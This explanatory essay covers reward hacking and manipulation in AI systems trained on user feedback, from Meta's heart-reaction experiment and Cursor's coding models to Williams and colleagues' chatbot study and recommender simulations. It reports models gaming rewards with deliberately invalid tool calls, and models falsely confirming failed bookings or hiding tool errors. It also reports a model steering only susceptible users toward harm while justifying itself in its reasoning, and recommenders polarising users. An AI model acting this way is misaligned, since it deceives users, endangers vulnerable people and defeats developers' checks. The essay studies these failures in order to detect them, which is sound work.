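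The paper proves that when the error is heavy-tailed, a model can earn arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, without getting any better. Suppose the error exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*², so that about one reply in a million has an error of at least 1,000. If the model learns to produce such an error in one reply per thousand, its average reward rises by at least 1, with a KL divergence of about 0.006 nats. Producing an error of at least a million in one reply per million adds as much again, with a divergence of only about 0.00001 nats. If the error were normally distributed, the first change would require a divergence of about 500 nats.

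Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real reward models have this problem. They collected the rewards that two open models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chat model. One test on random text was ambiguous, but the rewards for ordinary chat replies were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for text with extreme rewards. The best string they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was very improbable. Using it in 1% of replies would move the model about 13 nats from its original behaviour and raise the average reward by a few hundredths of a point.

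A reward model that returns the probability of a heart can't give more than 1, and a bounded reward rules out this kind of failure. Raw counts have no upper limit, and neither did Facebook's post scores, so a developer should expect the top of a ranking based on unbounded scores to consist of outliers.

However, the reassurance about thin tails depends on error being unrelated to quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. A commenter's counterexample in the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* shows that making the proxy more accurate for the best outputs can make selection worse. Quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality and is zero for all others. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from these middling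 outputs with lucky errors. As selection gets harder, the average quality of the selected outputs tends to 1, not to zero as the commenter expected. With the larger error on every output, it would keep rising, because the best outputs would also benefit from lucky errors.

Later work has relaxed the assumption that quality and error are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) report in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both have thin tails. The counterexample suggests that this result needs some condition on how the two are related. They also construct a case with thin-tailed quality and heavy-tailed error in which quality declines under further selection. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the strong regime, as opposed to a weak one in which selection stops helping. A developer can't tell from the formulas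 alone which regime applies to a product, because that requires knowing the errors on outputs nobody has rated yet.

### How far a developer can push a reward model

Experimenters can measure how the true score changes throughout optimisation if they have a way to calculate it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of replies, then optimised chat models against the smaller reward models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

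Under best-of-*n* selection, the gold score closely follows *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that *d* the chat model is no better than it was before. For reinforcement learning, the formula is *d*(α − β log *d*). The researchers guessed the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A larger chat model peaked at about the same *d* as a smaller one.

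The problem also occurs in some newer methods that skip the reward model and adjust the chat model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Correcting the training for reply length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

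The 2022 experiments left open how the safe distance depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) answer this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* with a model in which the average improvement can't exceed σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pN*)}). Here *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *N* is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of quality, and *p* is the share of all possible responses that would suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms limits the gain, so allowing too little movement wastes some of the data, while allowing more than the data can support brings no further reliable gain and risks overoptimisation.

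In tests with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, going from a thousand to a million raises it by only about 40%. A platform with huge numbers of likes can therefore train on them somewhat harder than a small one, but not in proportion to its data.

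These experiments all treat the rater's verdict as the truth. They measure how well a reward model predicts that verdict, so they can't show whether the rater rewards the wrong things. With hearts, the equivalent of the gold score is the number of hearts users actually give, and that number could keep rising long after replies start getting less useful.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive and linked to long-term satisfaction. They tested how well hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down on a person's first day with Meta AI predicted whether that person was still active 8 to 14 days later. Their regression controlled for some differences between users, such as how many prompts they wrote on the first day. When the share of messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher.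 The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. If the baseline is that half of users stay, 8% higher odds means that about 52% stay.

This is weak support for training on hearts. People who like the product probably both give more hearts and come back more, so hearts may not cause anyone to stay. Ten percentage points is also a hundred times the average rate of hearts. Even if the relationship were entirely causal, raising the average rate from 0.1% to 0.128% would improve the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

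The team then used the reward model for hearts to train three versions of the assistant. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
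| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on a refusal test | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 18.7% for the smaller increase and 18.7% to 37.4% for the larger. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can write many. If they were moderately wider, the interval for the larger increase would still exclude zero, but the interval for the smaller one might not.

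Han and colleagues describe the falls in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores of such a reward model have no natural zero, and only differences between them are meaningful. If the helpfulness model keeps the scale on which it was trained, annotators would prefer the better of two replies about 56% of the time when the scores differ by 0.25, and about 52% of the time when they differ by 0.07. The typical reply therefore got noticeably but not dramatically worse. These are also a model's estimates, and the paper reports no direct human ratings of the three versions.

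The version with the highest weight had nothing wrong with it by the standard of the overoptimisation experiments, because users really did give it more hearts. A developer who looked only at the live test would have concluded that the training had worked and should continue.

### Where the extra hearts came from

The system said goodbye at obviously odd moments. The version with a weight of 0.1 answered one greeting with a farewell, and when a user typed gibberish several times, the version with a weight of 0.3 said goodbye each time. Users often give a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one.

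But goodbyes explain little of the increase. If the baseline's average heart rate is scaled to 1 and messages with "bye" average 2, the others must average 0.993. Raising the share of messages with "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% then gives a new average of 0.028 × 2 + 0.972 × 0.993 = 1.021, an increase of about 2%. To account for the full 28%, messages with "bye" would have to get hearts at about fourteen times the average rate. The true contribution may well be below 2%, since the original ratio came mostly from goodbyes at sensible moments and an unwanted goodbye probably gets fewer hearts.

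Most of the gain therefore came from elsewhere, probably tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and a separate sentiment classifier rated them more positive. Their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth plausibly matters to people. Some of this may be real improvement, but the experiment can't separate it from friendliness that merely attracts hearts.

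Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This may have been a worse problem than the goodbyes, because a question such as "How can I help you further?" can be a formality but is sometimes how an assistant finds out what a person needs. Missing questions are also harder to notice in transcripts than absurd goodbyes.

The team could have predicted some of this from its training data. A simple method is to list features of a reply, such as "bye", exclamation marks, praise or a closing question, and compare how often each occurs in replies with and without hearts. This can only find features that someone thought to list. Another method is to read the replies that the reward model scores highest, which in Meta's case were often emotional farewells. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a different Meta team,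 which builds AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, routinely compares emoji, length and stock phrases in preferred and rejected replies, and checks them again in the model's own output after each stage of training.

### Why accurate predictions were not enough

Before the live test, Han and colleagues checked their reward model against ten earlier versions of the assistant. They scored each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts and compared the average scores with the changes in hearts that Meta had measured in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, which looked like strong evidence for the reward model. They concluded that the score could help decide which models to release, but only together with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

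The ten versions differed for ordinary reasons. None had been trained directly for hearts, so none had learned to favour replies that the reward model overrates. In the example with the trick, ten models that each used it once in a thousand replies would also produce an excellent correlation, because the trick would barely affect any model's average. It would matter only once training made it common.

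The sample also has only ten points, so a correlation of 0.95 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.80 and 0.99. More importantly, the correlation is between predicted and real hearts, so even a perfect one would not show whether more useful answers get more hearts.

The reward model still predicted hearts reasonably well after training. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two versions trained on hearts, compared with real increases of 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions were too high, as expected when training favours responses the model overrates, but both fall within the confidence intervals. The helpfulness score still fell because hearts were a poor measure of usefulness in this experiment, and a better predictor of hearts would not have fixed that.

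The team behind the AI characters had the opposite failure: the reward model itself stopped being a reliable guide. The team compares each new version with the previous one by counting how often the reward model scores the new replies higher. For version 12, this win rate rose to 70.7% on conversations with real users, although successful versions had stayed between 50% and 65%. On conversations with internal testers, it fell to 43.7%. In the live test, engagement per active user dropped by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. The warning is sensible, but the exact threshold is based on eight releases and one clear failure, and another product would need its own threshold.

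Their team also tried hearts as a signal but dropped them. It used only predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation of the chat, and only to select training examples. Trained annotators supplied the main reward, because the team found user reactions too noisy even after heavy filtering. Two groups at the same company, with similar data, therefore disagreed about how much to rely on hearts.

### Accepted and rejected code

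The company Cursor trains on a reaction that is closer to its intended goal. Its code editor suggests the programmer's next change, and the programmer accepts it by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion scores 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25 on average. The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%.

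The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The improvement came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected. This helps, because unwanted suggestions interrupt people, but the higher accept rate alone could give the impression that the model had become better at writing code. Rewarding the accept rate alone would have been worse, because a model can raise that rate by suggesting only the most obvious changes.

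Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours, each trained on users' responses to the previous one. In an A/B test, the model's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

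Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad ratings. It runs commands and reads files through tool calls, and Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid calls. On tasks it was likely to fail, the model learned to make invalid calls, because discarded examples could not count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The model also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward came from its edits and it was not penalised for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

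The direction of these errors depended on the details of the reward. Meta's assistant learned to ask fewer questions and Composer learned to ask more, although the right number depends on what the user needs. A developer can often predict such errors by checking how much reward the model gets for doing nothing, asking a question or producing an error. If any of these gets more reward than an honest attempt at a hard task, the model will tend to learn to do that instead.

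In the post on Composer, Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, because people trying to get work done notice when the model cheats. The researchers treat each hack as a bug report. This approach works best when users can check the result before they react to it. A programmer who keeps an edit for a week has usually run it, whereas someone who hearts a reply about a medical symptom usually can't tell whether it is correct.

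### Limiting the pressure

The simplest way to limit the signal's influence is to give it less weight. In Meta's experiment, lowering the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 kept about 35% of the extra hearts and 28% of the loss in helpfulness, so the loss per extra heart fell only slightly. Some side effects shrank much less, so a developer shouldn't assume that harm falls in proportion to the weight. The model trained at 0.1 still showed 62% of the increase in "bye", roughly the same drop in follow-up questions as at 0.3, and the whole increase in unsafe replies. Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes at 0.1, and they recommend trying several weights.

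A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits every change, including ones nobody anticipated. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, however, the penalty worked like stopping the training early. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved, and the penalty did not raise the score at a given distance. According to the paper, this finding may depend on the training settings.

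The penalty also barely increases when a system picks up a small, specific bad habit. Raising the share of replies with "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% can add as little as 0.017 nats, less than a thirtieth of what choosing the best of four drafts once adds. Meta used a penalty of this kind throughout, but the goodbyes still appeared.

The chi-squared divergence, Σ (*P* − *Q*)²/*Q*, is stricter about rare outputs. In the earlier example, making a one-in-a-million reply a thousand times more common adds about 1 to this measure, compared with 0.006 nats of KL divergence. A result by Cassidy Laidlaw and co-authors, cited in the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, shows that if the proxy and the goal are sufficiently correlated at the start, limiting this divergence also limits the gap between them after training. But the limit restricts good rare outputs as much as bad ones, so it suits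 a starting model that is already capable.

A minimum helpfulness score would prevent hearts from making up for an unhelpful answer. With a weighted sum, a high enough heart score can always outweigh a loss of helpfulness. Meta's arrangement was looser still, because each reward had its own set of prompts. On the prompts for hearts, Meta's software chose among four drafts by heart score alone, without checking whether the winner was helpful. Han and colleagues suggest making a high helpfulness score a condition for earning the heart reward. The software would first discard any draft below the minimum, then choose the remaining draft with the highest heart score. It would reject a goodbye in answer to a greeting but still allow one in answer to a goodbye.

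They did not test this, and it has a predictable weakness. Once a draft meets the minimum for helpfulness, it gains nothing from being more helpful, so training may let helpfulness fall to that minimum. Each prompt should therefore have its own minimum, set close to what the current assistant achieves on that prompt, because a single minimum would be too easy to meet on some prompts and impossible on others. Training will also favour drafts whose helpfulness the second reward model overrates, so people still need to grade a sample of the winning drafts.

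Reward models also go out of date as the assistant changes. One that Nie and colleagues trained on annotations up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices in live chats that December only 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Another that included the newer data matched them 67% of the time. Frequent retraining keeps the predictions accurate, but it also lets each version's tendencies influence the data used to train the next.

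## Checking whether the system influences the people who rate it

Even if a developer rewards a sensible reaction and limits how strongly training optimizes for it, the ratings may still mislead, because the system influences the people who give them. A single reply can earn a good rating by misleading the person who rates it, for example by confirming a hotel booking that failed. A series of outputs can also change what someone will like later, as when a feed makes a reader angrier about politics and therefore more likely to click on political posts. An auditor needs separate tests for these two effects because different kinds of training reward them.

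Training on single replies is enough to produce the false confirmation, even if the model doesn't plan ahead or remember the user. Suppose an honest report of the failed booking gets an average rating of 3 out of 10, and a false confirmation gets 9. The lie is rewarded in the same turn, so preference tuning makes such lies more common.

Changing a user's tastes affects only the user's later reactions. In reinforcement learning, the value of an output is *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where *r*₁ is the reward now, *r*₂ is the reward at the next step, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0, only the first reaction counts, so training does not directly reward changing the user. Users may still change, and the next round of feedback will reflect it, but the training did not select outputs for that effect.

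### A chatbot trained on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chat model learns from ratings that it can win by harmful means. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated four steps until the ratings stopped rising:

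1. The model talked to simulated users, for one or two turns each.
2. Another language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The software labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth "thumbs down".
4. Preference tuning on these labels produced the next version of the model.

The tuning method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, learns from individual replies marked good or bad. This suits real products, where people press a button under one reply and rarely compare two. A copy of the same Llama model played the user in three of the four tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the user in the fourth, about risky choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so the chat model never saw the same one twice in a training run.

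| Task | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as going back to a drug | To encourage the wish, sometimes with advice on how to carry it out |
| Booking help, where the booking tool fails | Apparent success; mentioning the error got poor ratings | To claim success, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
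| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers and encourage the user |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

After training, the model gave some harmful advice. A chef who had survived an overdose asked about using heroin before a critic's visit, and the model called a small hit a great idea. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of anti-rejection medicine would probably make little difference. Before training, the model had behaved well almost everywhere, except in some of its advice on risky choices. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

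The speed surprised the researchers, because their method finds new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies, and a safety-trained model rarely encourages drug use by chance. But slightly more encouraging replies got slightly better ratings, and that was apparently enough to lead the training toward harmful behaviour.

### When only a few users are susceptible

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy-style talk, since many people value a hard truth from a therapist, so Williams and colleagues split the users into two groups. Each conversation in this task began with a user profile, like the notes a chatbot's memory function keeps about someone. Susceptible users, who had traits such as depending too much on the chatbot's advice, gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, while the independent users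 did not.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the rest appropriate advice. In one demonstration, two users whose profiles differed only in character traits wrote the same message about losing their temper with their kitchen staff and wife. The model praised the independent user for admitting the harm and offered to explore its causes. It told the gullible user that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

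*On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, a blog post about the work, reports that the harm done to susceptible users barely depended on their share of the population. It argues that the number of examples matters more than the percentage. A model can talk about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris, and a product with a million raters would have 20,000 susceptible ones if 2% were susceptible.

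The model can learn to single out susceptible users even when their profiles reveal nothing as obvious as gullibility. In follow-up experiments, half the users were susceptible. In one version, the only clue was their favourite colour, and the model learned to treat people who liked red differently from people who liked blue faster than it had learned to use the original traits. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could only tell them apart from their second message. It then gave harmful replies to 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others.

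The share of susceptible users probably matters more when the clues are weak. If encouraging an independent user loses as much reward as encouraging a susceptible one gains, encouragement raises the expected reward only when the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. When 2% of users are susceptible, the clues must be more than 49 times as common among them as among the rest, while at 50% any clue that points toward susceptibility is enough. The experiment with 2% used informative profiles, so it doesn't establish that a model could pick out such a small group from one ambiguous message.

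### Two fixes that fell short

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples from two public datasets into every round of training. Even when these examples made up to 75% of the training data, they reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly in some tasks and did little in the others.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In one version, the model got a general instruction to look for harm, and in another it got a list of principles. In a third, it scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. In a fourth, the researchers used the removed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best, and their benefits did not add up when combined.

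In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival and wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the filtered model did not mention the error. It agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. This is harder for an auditor to detect than a false claim that the pass was booked, which the user would discover at the door.

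The filter failed for two reasons. In the booking and risky-choice tasks, the judge missed much of the subtle steering, even though its instructions for the booking task said that the user could not see the error and that hiding it was deceptive. In therapy-style talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce harmful replies. The researchers suspect that the model extrapolated from the borderline examples that remained: if mildly irresponsible encouragement always gets a better rating than none, training can push the model towards encouragement that the filter would have removed. Developers who filter the training data therefore still have to test the finished model.

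### Why standard tests missed the problem

In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through three public tests, on which higher scores are worse. The first measures how much a model's quiz answers change when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether the model's feedback on a poem, argument or solution becomes more favourable when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third checks the model's sentence completions for toxic language.

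| Model | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-style talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-style talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-style talk, with safety examples | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on a risky choice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
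| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The model that targeted 2% of users and the model that encouraged people to take risks both scored slightly better than the original. The model trained with extra safety examples scored clearly better on all three tests, but it still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations. Anyone who judged the models by the table would have preferred some of the dangerous ones to the original.

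The tests missed the problem partly because their prompts contain no user profile, so a model that misbehaves only with certain users lacks the cue that triggers the misbehaviour. They also measure different behaviour. Agreeing with a wrong quiz answer has little in common with inventing a restaurant reservation, and cheerful advice to skip one's medicine contains no toxic words. The harmful behaviour did sometimes carry over to other situations (the model trained on risky choices also lied about bookings), but the tests included no such situations.

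Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable substitute. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. One prompt included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully from taking methamphetamine, and the model still concluded in its reasoning that taking it was in his interest. An auditor who searches this reasoning for an admitted plan to manipulate people will mostly find sincere-sounding concern.

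### How much the simulated users matter

The obvious objection is that the users were language models told what sort of people to be, so no real person rated anything. The booking tool also always failed, and harmful choices led to good experiences unusually often. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to find out whether such behaviour can emerge, not how common it would be. They add that the experiment with 2% required only a small minority to reward harmful replies, and argue that repeating the work with real users would be expensive and ethically doubtful.

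This reply is convincing for the booking task, because users can't see a failed tool call that the assistant hides, so even a careful user may reward a false confirmation. It is incomplete for therapy-style talk. Some people surely reward encouragement that harms them, but they must also give enough ratings to affect the training. The experiment labelled an eighth of all conversations, whereas Meta's users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand. If susceptible users sent 2% of a million messages and gave hearts at the usual rate, they would give about 20 hearts. In a hundred million messages they would give about 2,000, so the risk is more plausible for a very large product than for a small one.

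There is some evidence from people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and co-authors in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things came from some of the few companies publicly known to optimise for user feedback. These cases are too few, and the companies differ from others in too many ways, to establish that optimising for feedback was the cause.

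The researchers repeated the experiment on three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Problematic behaviour increased significantly in these models too, so the result is not limited to one model. But Gemma-2 and Llama 3 are both from 2024 and much smaller than current leading models, which might be better at resisting the training or at recognising people they can mislead.

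### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

Experiments can directly test one link in this argument, whether people prefer replies that make their judgment worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The published study includes three experiments with 2,405 participants. The detailed figures below come from the 2025 preprint of the same title, which describes two of those experiments, with 1,604 participants.

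The team took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong. On average, the models told posters they were not at fault in 51% of cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one case in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human answer explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

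The human rate for these posts is zero only because the researchers picked posts that the community had condemned. A second group of readers would surely have excused some of the posters, so the gap between models and people is somewhat smaller than 51 points. Cheng and colleagues also tested 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible acts, including deception and self-harm, and report an endorsement rate of 47%. This rate counts only replies that took an explicit position, about 1,400 for the median model, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all replies. That is still a lot for statements about such acts.

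In the live experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version that affirmed their actions, about as often as commercial models do, or to one that did not. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Difference with the affirming chatbot | 95% confidence interval |
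|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Rating of the replies' quality | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |

People also trusted the affirming version more and were more willing to use it again. The effects on judgment were larger in another experiment, in which 804 participants read a fictional conflict and a single reply. Belief in being right rose by about 62%, compared with 25% in the live chats. The affirming chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, which may partly explain why people became less willing to apologise.

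The third row of the table is the most worrying for a developer who trains on ratings. The version that made people more certain and less conciliatory would win a comparison, with perceived quality about 9% higher. Personality, demographics and attitudes to AI made little difference to the size of the effects, so screening for unusually vulnerable users would not solve this problem.

The study measured people's intentions immediately after the chat, and some may have apologised the next day anyway. It also compared the two chatbots with each other, so part of the gap may come from the critical version making people doubt themselves, perhaps unfairly, since it too had only their side of the story. But people gave higher ratings to the version that told them they were right, whichever version was closer to the truth.

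### Recommender systems that change their users

The effects in those chats came from a single session. A recommender system serves the same person every day, so it has more opportunity to change what that person will click on next. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system that predicts clicks can become more accurate either by learning more about its users or by changing them so that they become easier to predict.

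Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for cases where a system learns to manipulate people's opinions because this increases their engagement later. A two-step example shows the incentive. A left-wing reader clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Suppose one right-wing post annoys her so much that she then clicks on 75% of left-wing posts.

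| First post | Second post | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | Left-wing | 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 |
| Right-wing | Left-wing | 0.10 + 0.75 = 0.85 |

A system trained only on the next click starts with the left-wing post, since 0.40 is more than 0.10. A system that counts both clicks equally starts with the right-wing post and provokes her. A system that multiplies the second click by a discount factor γ does the same if 0.10 + 0.75γ is more than 0.40 + 0.40γ, which requires γ above about 0.86.

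The jump from 40% to 75% is implausibly large, but over a longer session a much smaller rise is enough to make up for the lost clicks. With 30 posts, showing only left-wing ones earns 12 clicks on average. Starting with one right-wing post instead loses 0.3 clicks, which the system recovers if the reader's click rate on the other 29 posts rises from 40% to just over 41%.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation of this kind, with 30 recommendations per session, three political sources and five types of user. Seeing posts from the opposing side gradually made users more likely to click on posts from their own side. With left-wing users, the recommender, which learned by trial and error, spent most of the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then spent much of the second quarter showing them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on, and later got more clicks when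 it showed them left-wing posts. It exploited polarisation with every type of user except the centrist.

The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, based on studies suggesting that exposure to opposing posts can polarise people. The experiment therefore shows that a system will find and use such an effect if one exists, but not how strong the effect is in real readers.

Krueger and colleagues found that the simple solution of setting γ to zero can fail. In one of their tests, an agent can always take half a point now, but doing so loses it a full point at the next step. Agents trained only on the immediate reward took the half point, as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Many agents now learned to give up the half point, although the reward had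 not changed. Agents that had happened to pass it up earlier were doing better by the time of the comparison, so the selection favoured them.

The same thing happened in a toy news recommender. The outer loop compared 20 recommenders every ten steps by how well they predicted clicks. It made them more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted sooner towards a single type. Moving the recommenders between different groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked in the simple tests but failed here.

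Launch decisions are also an outer loop. A team may train a feed on immediate clicks and then launch the version with the best retention after three months. A platform compares far fewer versions than these experiments did, so the selection is weaker, but it can still favour a version that changes its users.

The mix of users can also change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like constant agreement and half don't. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second return each month, the first group makes up 71% of the remaining users after five months. Average ratings of agreeable replies go up, although each person would rate them the same as before. Participants' preference for returning to the affirming chatbot suggests that this could happen in practice.

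In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues predict such changes before a launch by training a model of how people's preferences respond to what they see. They then estimate how much a person would value the recommendations according to the preferences they started with, or those they would have developed under random recommendations. A system is suspect if it scores well only by the preferences it has produced. In their simulations, penalising such systems during training kept users' preference shifts significantly closer to those the researchers had defined as safe.

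The approach relies on a model of how preferences lead to choices, and nobody can check that model by observing preferences directly. Continuing to serve people's old tastes is not a safe default either. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics on their own. A system with an outdated profile would keep serving that person badly.

All three studies used simulated users, though Carroll and colleagues say their method could later work with real data. The closest evidence from real feeds comes from the 2020 election experiments, which found no measurable change in political attitudes. But people's taste in posts could have changed even if their politics didn't. The experiments also compared ranked feeds with chronological ones, rather than systems trained on the next click with systems trained on later clicks.

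### Checks an auditor can run

The first check is to compare the system's behaviour across groups of users. An auditor takes real prompts from the training data, attaches different user profiles to each, and compares the replies before and after training. Looking at groups separately can greatly reduce the data required. Suppose training raises the rate of harmful replies from 1% to 5%, but only for 2% of users. The rate across all users rises from 1% to 1.08%. To detect this with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 250,000 replies from each version of the system. Within the affected group, about 280 replies from each version would be enough.

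It is hard to know which groups of users to compare. Gullibility is an obvious trait to check, but in the experiment with favourite colours, no auditor would have thought to compare people who like red with people who like blue. An auditor can search for such groups by first reading the conversations of users whose ratings rose most after the update. The auditor can also give the old and new versions the same prompts with thousands of real profiles and look for the profiles where the replies differ most. Twenty comparisons at 5% significance will produce about one false alarm, so the auditor should confirm any suspicious group with new conversations.

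Outsiders can't do most of this because they don't have the training prompts or the profiles. In the comments on *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, the researchers estimate that a developer could afford to run tests periodically with every user's stored memory. They expect these tests to catch some of the harmful behaviour but miss some, for the same reason their filters did. Developers should therefore also check the assistant's claims against their own records. If the assistant reports a booking but the log contains an error, the developer can detect the false claim without needing a judge to assess the assistant's tone.

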